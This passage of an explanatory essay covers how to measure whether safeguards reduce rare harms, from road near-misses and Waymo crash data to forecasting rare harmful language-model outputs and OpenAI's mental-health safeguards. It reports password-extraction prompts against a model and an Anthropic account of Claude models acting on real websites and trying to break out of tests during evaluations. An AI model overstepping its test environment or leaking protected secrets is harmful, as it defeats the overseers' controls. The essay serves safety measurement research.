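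The way researchers select near misses can also make them differ from actual accidents. NHTSA defines a near-crash as a situation that requires a rapid evasive maneuver. A distracted driver who doesn't react at all may crash, but can't have a near-crash by braking in time. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzen, 2014) found that near-crashes in which a car almost hit the vehicle ahead differed greatly from actual crashes of that kind. Jonasson and Rootzen were surprised to conclude that the crashes in their data, rather than the near-crashes, had little relevance for improving safety. The mismatch is therefore a reason to distrust the ratio between near-crashes and crashes, but not to discard the near-crashes.

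Heinrich's idea is more plausible when minor and severe accidents share a cause. The company might reasonably study misplaced decimal points that cost $50 to learn about ones that cost $500,000, since the agent makes the same mistake in both cases. It has no similar reason to think that studying these mistakes would teach it about attacks.

### Predicting crashes from traffic conflicts

Traffic engineers don't need to assume a fixed ratio, because they can measure how close each near miss came to being a crash. They often film a junction and calculate the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Encounters in which this time gets very short are called conflicts, and a crash is an encounter in which it reaches zero. Engineers fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the conflicts and extrapolate to zero. If a conflict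 is an encounter with a time to collision below c seconds, then

P(crash | conflict) = (1 + γc/σ)^(−1/γ)

Suppose a junction has 1,000 conflicts a year, with c = 1.5 and σ = 0.4. If γ is −0.2, about one conflict in 1,000 becomes a crash, so the junction should have about one crash a year. If γ is −0.25, it should have one every 65 years. If γ is below about −0.27, crashes are impossible under the model.

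Predictions this sensitive need careful validation, and the results so far are encouraging but weak. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used near-collisions from 250,000 kilometers of driving to estimate how often rear-end collisions occur, and called the estimates "reasonable" compared with crash statistics.

Arun, Haque and colleagues (2022), in *How many are enough?*, predicted severe crashes, which is closer to what a safeguard evaluation needs. They filmed rear-end conflicts at three junctions in Brisbane and measured how close each came to a crash and how violent the crash would have been. Their models predicted between 0.40 and 0.48 severe crashes a year, and the observed rate was 0.4. But the observed rate comes from only two crashes in five years, and its 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 1.4. Some of the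 agreement is luck, because even if the true rate were 0.4 and a model predicted it exactly, only about 27% of five-year periods would have two crashes.

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, predicted crash rates from near misses in simulated traffic, a method that would let engineers test a safeguard before building it. They simulated five junctions in Leeds for five hours each, using a driving model trained on recorded traffic. When they analyzed each hour separately and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% intervals for the real crash rates. When they pooled the five hours, only three did. At one junction, where the real rate was 1 crash a year, the prediction was 1.79 with separate hours and 0.01 with pooled hours.

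These intervals are also so wide that predictions can easily fall within them. One junction had a single crash in three years, so any prediction from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year would have counted as a success. As printed, Liu and colleagues' formula scales up the crash probability of one conflict by time but doesn't multiply it by the number of conflicts, so even the successful predictions are hard to interpret.

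The simulated crashes themselves were useless for predicting real crash rates. The simulation produced no crashes at three junctions, and at the other two it produced enough to imply 1,752 and 47,304 crashes a year, compared with real rates of 0.67 and 2.67. Liu and colleagues think the driving model's training data contained many near misses but few or no crashes. Developers who use a model to simulate attackers or customers could have the same problem, with a simulator that imitates ordinary behavior well but is badly inaccurate for disasters.

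*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson) found that the choice of near-miss measure matters too. *Assessing traffic conflict/crash relationships with extreme value theory* (Ali, Haque and Mannering, 2023) lists this choice and the necessary sample size among the field's open problems. *Conflict-Based Models for Real-Time Crash Risk Assessment* (Jackai, Feudjio and colleagues, 2026) adds that results remain sensitive to the threshold and that few studies have tested whether a model works at new sites.

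Some researchers already use extreme value theory to judge interventions. Zheng and Sayed's *Application of Extreme Value Theory for Before-After Road Safety Analysis* compares serious conflicts before and after a change to a road, because serious conflicts resemble crashes more than ordinary conflicts do. But extreme value theory doesn't remove confounding. In Morando's *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)*, adaptive cruise control appeared to raise the risk compared with manual driving. Morando attributes this to the manual drivers being unusually cautious.

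Near misses may be more useful as a warning than as proof of safety. In automated driving, a false alarm may cause an unnecessary delay, but false reassurance can get someone killed. Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* found that, in a hypothetical development project, monitoring near misses greatly reduced the public's exposure to an unsafe driving function compared with waiting to count harmful events.

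### How close a language model comes to a harmful answer

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it the next time. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a particular harmful behavior. Like time to collision, it measures how close a test came to failure even when nothing went wrong.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest query in a large deployment from a small test. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

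score = −log(−log p)

Jones and colleagues then take the test's ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions these points will lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, even if the test had only 1,000 queries. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the Gumbel distribution, one of the three types that the maximum of a large sample can approach.

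On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is typically 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast for the highest probability is about 10^(−2.7), or 0.2%, among 10,000 queries and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7%, among 100,000.

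Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models, which are now several generations old. Most of their misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes much less compute to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test and deployment sizes, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. However, most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below 0.02.

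The Gumbel-tail method, which fitted a curve to only the ten highest scores, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that used all the scores. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method overestimates the risk more often than it underestimates it. But a developer who relies on it will still be falsely reassured about a third of the time.

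The combined risk from many queries can be high even when the riskiest single query is unlikely to cause harm. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of about 1.3 powers of ten when they used 1,000 test queries.

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating both sets in the same way. Their simulated deployments were at most a few thousand times the size of the test. In real deployments, the distribution shifts as users find new uses for a model and attackers change their queries when old ones fail.

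### Estimating rare probabilities with fewer samples

If a query produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a developer who samples 500 answers will probably see none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce this problem. They sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then correct for the modification by weighting each harmful answer:

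weight = probability under the original model / probability under the modified model

Suppose one answer in ten from the modified model is harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. Among 500 answers from the modified model, about 50 will be harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is therefore 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

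Angell and colleagues used this method to match the results of brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to judge which answers are harmful. If the modified model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answers that the original model gives, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples may show no sign of the problem.

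The same experiments show that testing a model once per query can miss most of the queries it would answer harmfully if asked many times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when tested once on each. After 10,000 tries per query, it had answered 74% of the queries harmfully at least once.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. These harmless-looking changes often shifted the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case, the probability rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

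They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every query in the second group closely resembled one in the first. The result is therefore much weaker evidence about new kinds of requests.

### Rare kinds of query, and models that are easier to forecast

Even if test queries and future queries come from the same distribution, a small test can miss the rare queries most likely to cause a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied a model instructed never to reveal a password. Only 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective at extracting it. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. When the test misses them, its highest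 scores come from ordinary prompts, and extrapolating from those scores can give a forecast that is far too low.

The forecasts also failed on real conversations. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method of Jones and colleagues to user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. For a developer whose users send many kinds of prompts, some of them rare, this result matters more than the 34% figure.

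Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small simulated test and a large simulated deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords, and by a factor of 14 in a simple game where an agent had to avoid traps.

Accurate forecasts alone don't make a model safe. In an early version, training cut the forecasts' squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block training signals that would raise a prompt's risk. With this protection, the highest probability of a leak fell sharply along with the forecast error.

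Another danger of training against a risk score is that the model can lower its score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later in the reply. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before this training and in none after it. The models they trained had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The method also needs large sets of prompts similar to those the model will face.

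### The same queries with and without a safeguard

A customer's session runs only once, but a developer can run a recorded query twice, with the safeguard on and with it off. Since the two groups contain exactly the same queries, confounding by the type of query disappears. Suppose the company runs 10,000 recorded attacks in a copy of its system, where no real money can move:

| | Harm with checker | No harm with checker |
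|---|---|---|
| Harm without checker | 10 | 30 |
| No harm without checker | 5 | 9,955 |

The checker reduces harmful results from 40 to 15. The evidence comes from the 35 attacks that ended differently in the two runs, of which 30 were harmful only without the checker and 5 only with it. If the checker had no effect, each of these attacks would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 5 would be about 1 in 45,000.

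Five attacks in the table caused harm only with the checker on. The agent's answers vary by chance, so these results don't prove that the checker ever makes things worse. The company could run each of the five attacks several thousand times with the checker on and off, then compare the elicitation probabilities. If an attack is consistently more likely to cause harm with the checker on, the company has found a flaw that comparing totals would miss.

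A paired test can correctly measure the checker's effect on each kind of attack but misestimate its overall effect in real use, where the mix of attacks may differ. Suppose the checker stops 90% of the harmful results from crude attacks and 10% of those from attacks tailored to a particular customer. If, without the checker, crude attacks cause 90 of every 100 harmful results in the test and tailored attacks cause the other 10, the checker cuts harmful results by 82%. If those shares are reversed in real use, it cuts them by only 18%.

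In a long session, once the checker blocks an action, the recording also no longer shows what the agent and the attacker would have done next. The company has to simulate this, and the Leeds junctions show how unreliable simulated disasters can be. A harmful result in a test is only a surrogate for a customer's loss, because a bank might still reverse the payment.

The company can correct the test set's mix of attacks by recording which kinds reach its unprotected holdout customers and weighting the test results to match. It can't do this for kinds of attack missing from the test set, because it has no results for them.

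## What have measurements from real deployments shown?

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes unusually complete data on severe incidents, including crashes, miles driven and a comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo reports that they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

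### Three crashes where people would have had 58

The headline result gives a percentage reduction and a difference of 55 crashes, but not the two counts, which can be inferred from the figures for each city. Waymo had about 0.02 serious crashes per million miles over 82.4 million miles in the San Francisco Bay Area, which implies two crashes, and about 0.01 over 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, which implies one. It had none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. If Waymo had three crashes in total, the unrounded reduction of 94.82% implies about 58 for human drivers (3 / 0.0518), and the difference matches the published 55. The count of three is still an inference from rounded figures. Readers can check it against Waymo's downloadable list of crashes.

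The exact 95% interval for a count of three is 0.62 to 8.77. Dividing those limits by 58 gives ratios of about 0.01 to 0.15, which is a reduction of 85% to 99%. Chance variation in the human rate adds little uncertainty, because that rate is based on billions of miles.

Earlier versions of the same page imply that Waymo had three serious crashes by December 2025, compared with 38 expected, and still only three by March 2026, compared with 50 expected. Between those dates, it drove about 100 million more miles without another serious crash. At its earlier rate, it would have averaged 1.8 serious crashes over that distance and had none about 17% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the cars improved.

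The reduction may also reflect missing or late police reports, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the crash "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the counties where it operates, using state police records for human crashes and official estimates for human mileage. It leaves freeways out of both the human and Waymo figures because its cars have driven few freeway miles.

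Crash risk varies a lot between city streets, so Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. Suppose human drivers crash four times per million miles downtown and once per million in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown, for an average of 1.6. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. A fleet with 1.6 crashes per million miles would then match the human average for the city, but crash about half as often as people driving the same mix of streets.

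The weighting doesn't account for time of day, because the official mileage comes only as annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more of their driving then than human drivers do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

Under-reporting of human crashes also makes Waymo's safety advantage look smaller for some outcomes. Waymo must report any crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers don't report about 32% of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore divides the human injury-crash rate by about 0.68, which raises it to 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, an 82% reduction. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this adjustment for serious injuries or air-bag deployments.

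Counting in different units can also distort the comparison. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, but official statistics often count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company that compared its crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

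### Independent and insurance analyses

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, rather than estimating which human crashes are missing (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which described 977 separate incidents. Dropping events such as scrapes in parking garages left 736. A classification stood if at least two of the three researchers agreed on it, and they settled the rest by discussion.

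Of 159 crashes judged possibly reportable, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which drove about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68% (interval 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The results for some road users, such as cyclists, are far less certain. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, with an interval from 62% fewer to 3.7 times as many.

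The IIHS analysis is independent, but some of its data came from Waymo, which supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes from narratives written by the companies, then compared the results with the recorded points of contact. In 26 crashes the contact data identified the automated car as the striking vehicle, but the model classified it that way in only seven. Jang suggests that the model picked up the operators' framing. Human readers may be less influenced by that framing, but they work from the same text.

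The two approaches' results differ most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 35% fewer crashes there, though Streetsblog USA (2026) notes that this may reflect inconsistent police reporting. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues' figures give a 76% reduction, while Waymo reports 90%.

The human benchmarks differ even more. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. In Phoenix the two estimates are 1.33 and 1.95, a ratio of 1.47, which the under-reporting adjustment alone would produce. The San Francisco ratio is 5.3, so something else must account for a further factor of about 3.6. Geography probably explains most of that, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area and did not weight it toward the dense streets where Waymo drives most.

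More than half of the 58 expected serious crashes come from San Francisco. If the city's benchmark is 3.6 times too high, the expected total falls to about 34. The three observed crashes would still be a 91% reduction, with an interval from 74% to 98%, so even a large disagreement about the benchmark would not reverse the result.

Insurance claims data do not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims with a baseline from over 500,000 claims. Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re* reports nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles, which are 88% and 92% below the baseline. With two injury claims against about 25 expected, the interval for the reduction in injury claims is 71% to 99%.

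The study also compared Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic emergency braking. Waymo (2024) reports reductions of 86% and 90% in this comparison. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference. But some injury claims are for minor injuries such as a sore neck, so the study gives only indirect evidence about the most severe crashes.

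### Which crashes disappeared

Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with any reported injury, against 1,023 expected. The reduction varies widely by type:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
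| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| After an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Intersections account for almost half of the total reduction. Front-to-rear crashes fell least and now make up nearly half of the remaining crashes. One would expect this pattern if the software rarely makes the mistakes that cause crashes but can't stop other drivers from making them. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into Waymos from behind 40% less often than into human-driven vehicles, though the interval for that estimate just includes no difference.

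Jang's study reaches a similar result without using mileage, so it can include operators that don't publish theirs. Among human drivers, a vehicle in a rear-end crash is equally likely to be striking or struck. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time they were struck. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic also made up a smaller share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. Comparing the mix of crash types can't show whether automated vehicles crash less often overall, because the mix would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

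Individual crash reports help show which kinds of mistakes remain. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Where the Waymo may have contributed, it was usually by being too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place. In Scottsdale, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

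### Deaths alone

Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but publishes no separate result for them, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles they drove in the study. They had none, but this is weak evidence that they are safer, because it would happen a third of the time even if they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers.

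The first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car came less than three weeks after their data ended. In January 2025, an SUV in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, at high speed and killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, ran into the back of a Waymo and died after another car hit him. These two crashes are probably among the three serious ones in Waymo's record, since it counts crashes regardless of fault.

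At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes. If these two were the only ones, Waymo had 67% fewer, but the interval runs from a 96% reduction to a 21% increase. The calculation assumes that the human rate from the earlier study fits the roads Waymo uses now. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car struck him and knocked him into a Waymo. That crash falls outside both the period and the five metropolitan areas.

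Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations start from crashes that human drivers had, so they can't reveal new kinds of fatal crashes that the software might cause.

### Objections and Waymo's replies

A robotaxi often drives with nobody inside, so fewer people are there to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 66% of the human drivers' crashes injured someone, compared with only 28% of the driverless cars' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in injury rates.

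Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that air bags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Air-bag crashes fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole result. Adjusting for empty seats makes sense when measuring how well the software drives, but not when measuring the benefit to the city, because having fewer people at risk is part of that benefit.

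The average for human drivers includes people who drive drunk or look at their phones. Waymo says it uses this average because it wants to measure its effect on driving as it is, and because nobody records how many miles people drive sober. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare the cars with either average drivers or attentive ones. A car could have a far better record than the average driver and still be worse than an attentive one.

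Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police data also leave out drivers whose cars weren't touched. This treats both sides alike, but it can hide a kind of harm that robotaxis might cause more often than human drivers. In October 2025, a Waymo entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison would exclude this crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing hit the Waymo.

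Crash statistics omit harms that don't involve a crash. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2026), describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. A delay like that could cause a patient's death.

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objections that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has already mapped, and that catastrophic crashes are rare. Cars running the same software can also fail together. In April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go apparently shut down across Wuhan, leaving robotaxis stopped on city streets and freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. The interval of 85% to 99% assumes that crashes are independent, so it does not account for a bad software update that stops a thousand cars at once.

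Cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more. If Waymo's crash rate is 80% lower than human drivers', its cars would have to drive five times the miles they replace before crashes increased. Waymo says total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel its benefit, which is too pessimistic. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey adds a little risk, because it replaces no human driving.

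These results don't extend to other companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that Waymo's competitors don't share their mileage, and IIHS wants federal regulators to require them to. Understanding AI reports that Tesla redacts nearly all the important details from its crash reports, including the description of what happened.

### A driving system is not a single safeguard

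Waymo compares human drivers with a package of software, sensors, new cars, detailed maps, remote assistants and company rules about where to drive. The comparison provides strong evidence that this package reduces serious crashes on the streets where Waymo operates. It can't show how much any one part contributes, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if Waymo removed its remote assistants.

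The record also combines data from years of software releases. Waymo correctly notes that splitting it by release would reduce statistical power, but the combined result could hide a recent release that is worse than earlier ones.

Waymo could test a safeguard, such as a backup braking system, by turning it on in a random half of its cars. Serious crashes are too rare to use as the outcome. At a rate of three per 271 million miles, each group would have to drive about 4.2 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting a safeguard that halves them. Waymo drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, so at that pace the experiment would last more than 40 years. Air-bag crashes are about 26 times as common, so using them instead would shorten the experiment to under two years, but only if the safeguard also halves those.

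Waymo could learn more from each crash by using its estimates of how much each vehicle's speed changed on impact. The change was less than one mile per hour in 41% of the vehicle crashes it reported. Speed change is a continuous measure of severity, which the methods for extreme quantiles require. Waymo says there is no reliable equivalent for human drivers, but it wouldn't need one to compare two halves of its own fleet.

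### ChatGPT and mental health crises

OpenAI has come closer to measuring the effect of particular safeguards, but it has not measured their effect on harm. In October 2025 it changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people who show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts, or emotional dependence on the chatbot. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimates that undesired responses fell by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. A response counts as undesired if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, which outside mental health experts reviewed.

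OpenAI measured the change in three ways. It estimated how often undesired responses occurred in real use, had a program grade responses to difficult test conversations, and asked clinicians to rate responses to difficult conversations. The program's results appear here as falls in the share of undesired responses, calculated from the compliance scores OpenAI published:

| Subject | Real use | Automated tests | Clinicians' ratings |
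|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% | 42% |

The first two columns compare the updated GPT-5 with the August version, but the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI chose test conversations that models were likely to fail on, so failure rates in the tests are much higher than in ordinary use.

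Disagreement among the clinicians may explain part of the gap, because random grading errors make a good safeguard look less effective. The clinicians reached the same verdict on 71% to 77% of responses. Two clinicians who each misjudge 15% of responses at random would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of undesired responses fell from 40% to 8%, a reduction of 80%, these two would report a fall from 43% to about 21%, a reduction of only 52%.

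Estimates from real use matter most and are the hardest to make. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of such messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Among ten million messages, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so more than nine in ten flags would be false.

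If the update cut undesired responses from 30% to 10% in the real cases, and 1% of the false ones counted as undesired both before and after, the total would fall from 370 to 190. The measured reduction would then be 49%, compared with 67% in the real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off between catching more cases and flagging fewer harmless ones, and warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect its numbers. It gives no intervals or sample sizes for the estimates from real use.

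These estimates also compare two periods instead of two randomly chosen groups of users. If the people who sought help in October had less severe problems than those in August, responses would have improved anyway. OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks, and it isn't possible to tell how much of the 65% came from each measure.

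### A better answer is not a measured reduction in harm

OpenAI measured whether the model's responses followed its guidelines, not what happened to the people who read them. A response may break the guidelines by leaving out a hotline number without doing any harm, and one that follows them may still fail to help or lead someone to switch to a more agreeable chatbot. Following the guidelines is therefore a surrogate outcome, and OpenAI's announcement contains no evidence on how closely it tracks self-harm or hospital visits.

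The percentage also weights every undesired response equally, so an update could achieve the full 65% without preventing any of the few responses that encourage suicide. OpenAI could deal with this by publishing a separate rate for the worst responses.

The next results were for the same kind of outcome. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, OpenAI's changes improved safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

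These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 40% to 60%, which removes a third of the unsafe ones, or from 60% to 90%, which removes three-quarters. All the results come from internal tests that imitate dangerous situations. OpenAI can evidently run the same model with and without the summaries, because it compared the two in ordinary conversations and found that users had no meaningful preference. A randomized test of this safeguard would therefore be straightforward to set up.

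Measuring harm would be much harder. OpenAI could ask consenting users about their wellbeing some weeks after a flagged conversation, or work with a health system that can link usage to emergency visits. Both raise serious privacy problems, and the people in most danger may be the least likely to answer a survey. It would also be very hard to justify withholding the safeguard from a comparison group when the users are suicidal.

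### Anthropic turns off the internet

Anthropic's October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

Cutting the connection should prevent such incidents in those evaluations almost by definition. A later count of zero, like Cruise's collision record once its cars were off the road, would therefore not be evidence that the models had become safer. It would be more useful to check whether the suspension really cuts the connection and what happens to risk elsewhere.

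It matters whether a safeguard actually cuts the internet connection, because several earlier incidents happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that the same partner had built the tests behind all four incidents Anthropic found. A rule against live access wouldn't have stopped these incidents, since everyone involved already believed the tests had none.

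The incident rate depends heavily on the measure of exposure. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. In July, according to Axios, Anthropic had reviewed about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. If all four incidents were among them, the rate was one in 35,000. Judging the suspension requires the number of runs in which the model could actually reach the internet, which neither denominator provides.

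To estimate the effect, Anthropic would have to log at least the following for every run, before and after the change:

- the model version, the type of task and the number of actions taken;
- whether the run was supposed to have internet access, and whether a network test showed that it did;
- every attempt to reach an outside system, including blocked attempts;
- which other safeguards were on;
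- any effect on an outside system, graded for severity on the same scale in both periods.

Anthropic added several other safeguards at around the same time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a person when the model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The company also began running automated monitors over transcripts, which makes incidents easier to find. A before-and-after count would therefore combine the effects of the suspension, better blocking and better detection. Having reviewers use the same method to examine a random sample of transcripts from each period would correct for the change in detection.

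Even with a perfect log, detecting a drop in incidents would take many runs. If there were four independent incidents in 141,000 runs before the suspension and none afterward, it would take about 214,000 later runs for the difference to reach p below 0.05. But if one partner's mistake caused all four, they are closer to a single event, and the same test would need 5.5 million later runs.

The suspension may also shift risk elsewhere. Staff who need the internet for a task could run it as ordinary internal use instead of as an evaluation, so the log should cover both. More worryingly, tests without a live internet may miss dangerous behavior that later appears when customers use the model. The suspension would then reduce incidents during testing but increase them after release. To detect this, Anthropic would have to record which tests it canceled or replaced with simulations, and check whether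 later incidents involve abilities those tests would have covered.

If Anthropic restores access, it will have a much better opportunity to learn. It could first restore access for a random half of low-risk evaluations, limited to approved websites, and compare how many attempts to reach other sites occur in each half. Attempts are far more common than break-ins, and Anthropic could record them while blocking them all.

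### The three cases side by side

| | Waymo | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Driverless miles, published by area | Sensitive conversations, published only as shares of users and messages | Runs that could reach the internet |
| Reporting | Crash reports required by federal rules | The company's own detection and grading | The company's own searches and disclosures |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on similar streets | Earlier models | Evaluations before the suspension |
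| Outcome | Injuries, deaths and air-bag deployments | Responses that break the company's guidelines | Effects on outside systems |

Only Waymo has measured harm to people against a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. It could do this partly because police, hospitals and insurers had been recording car crashes long before robotaxis existed. No comparable records exist for chatbot conversations or break-ins by AI agents.

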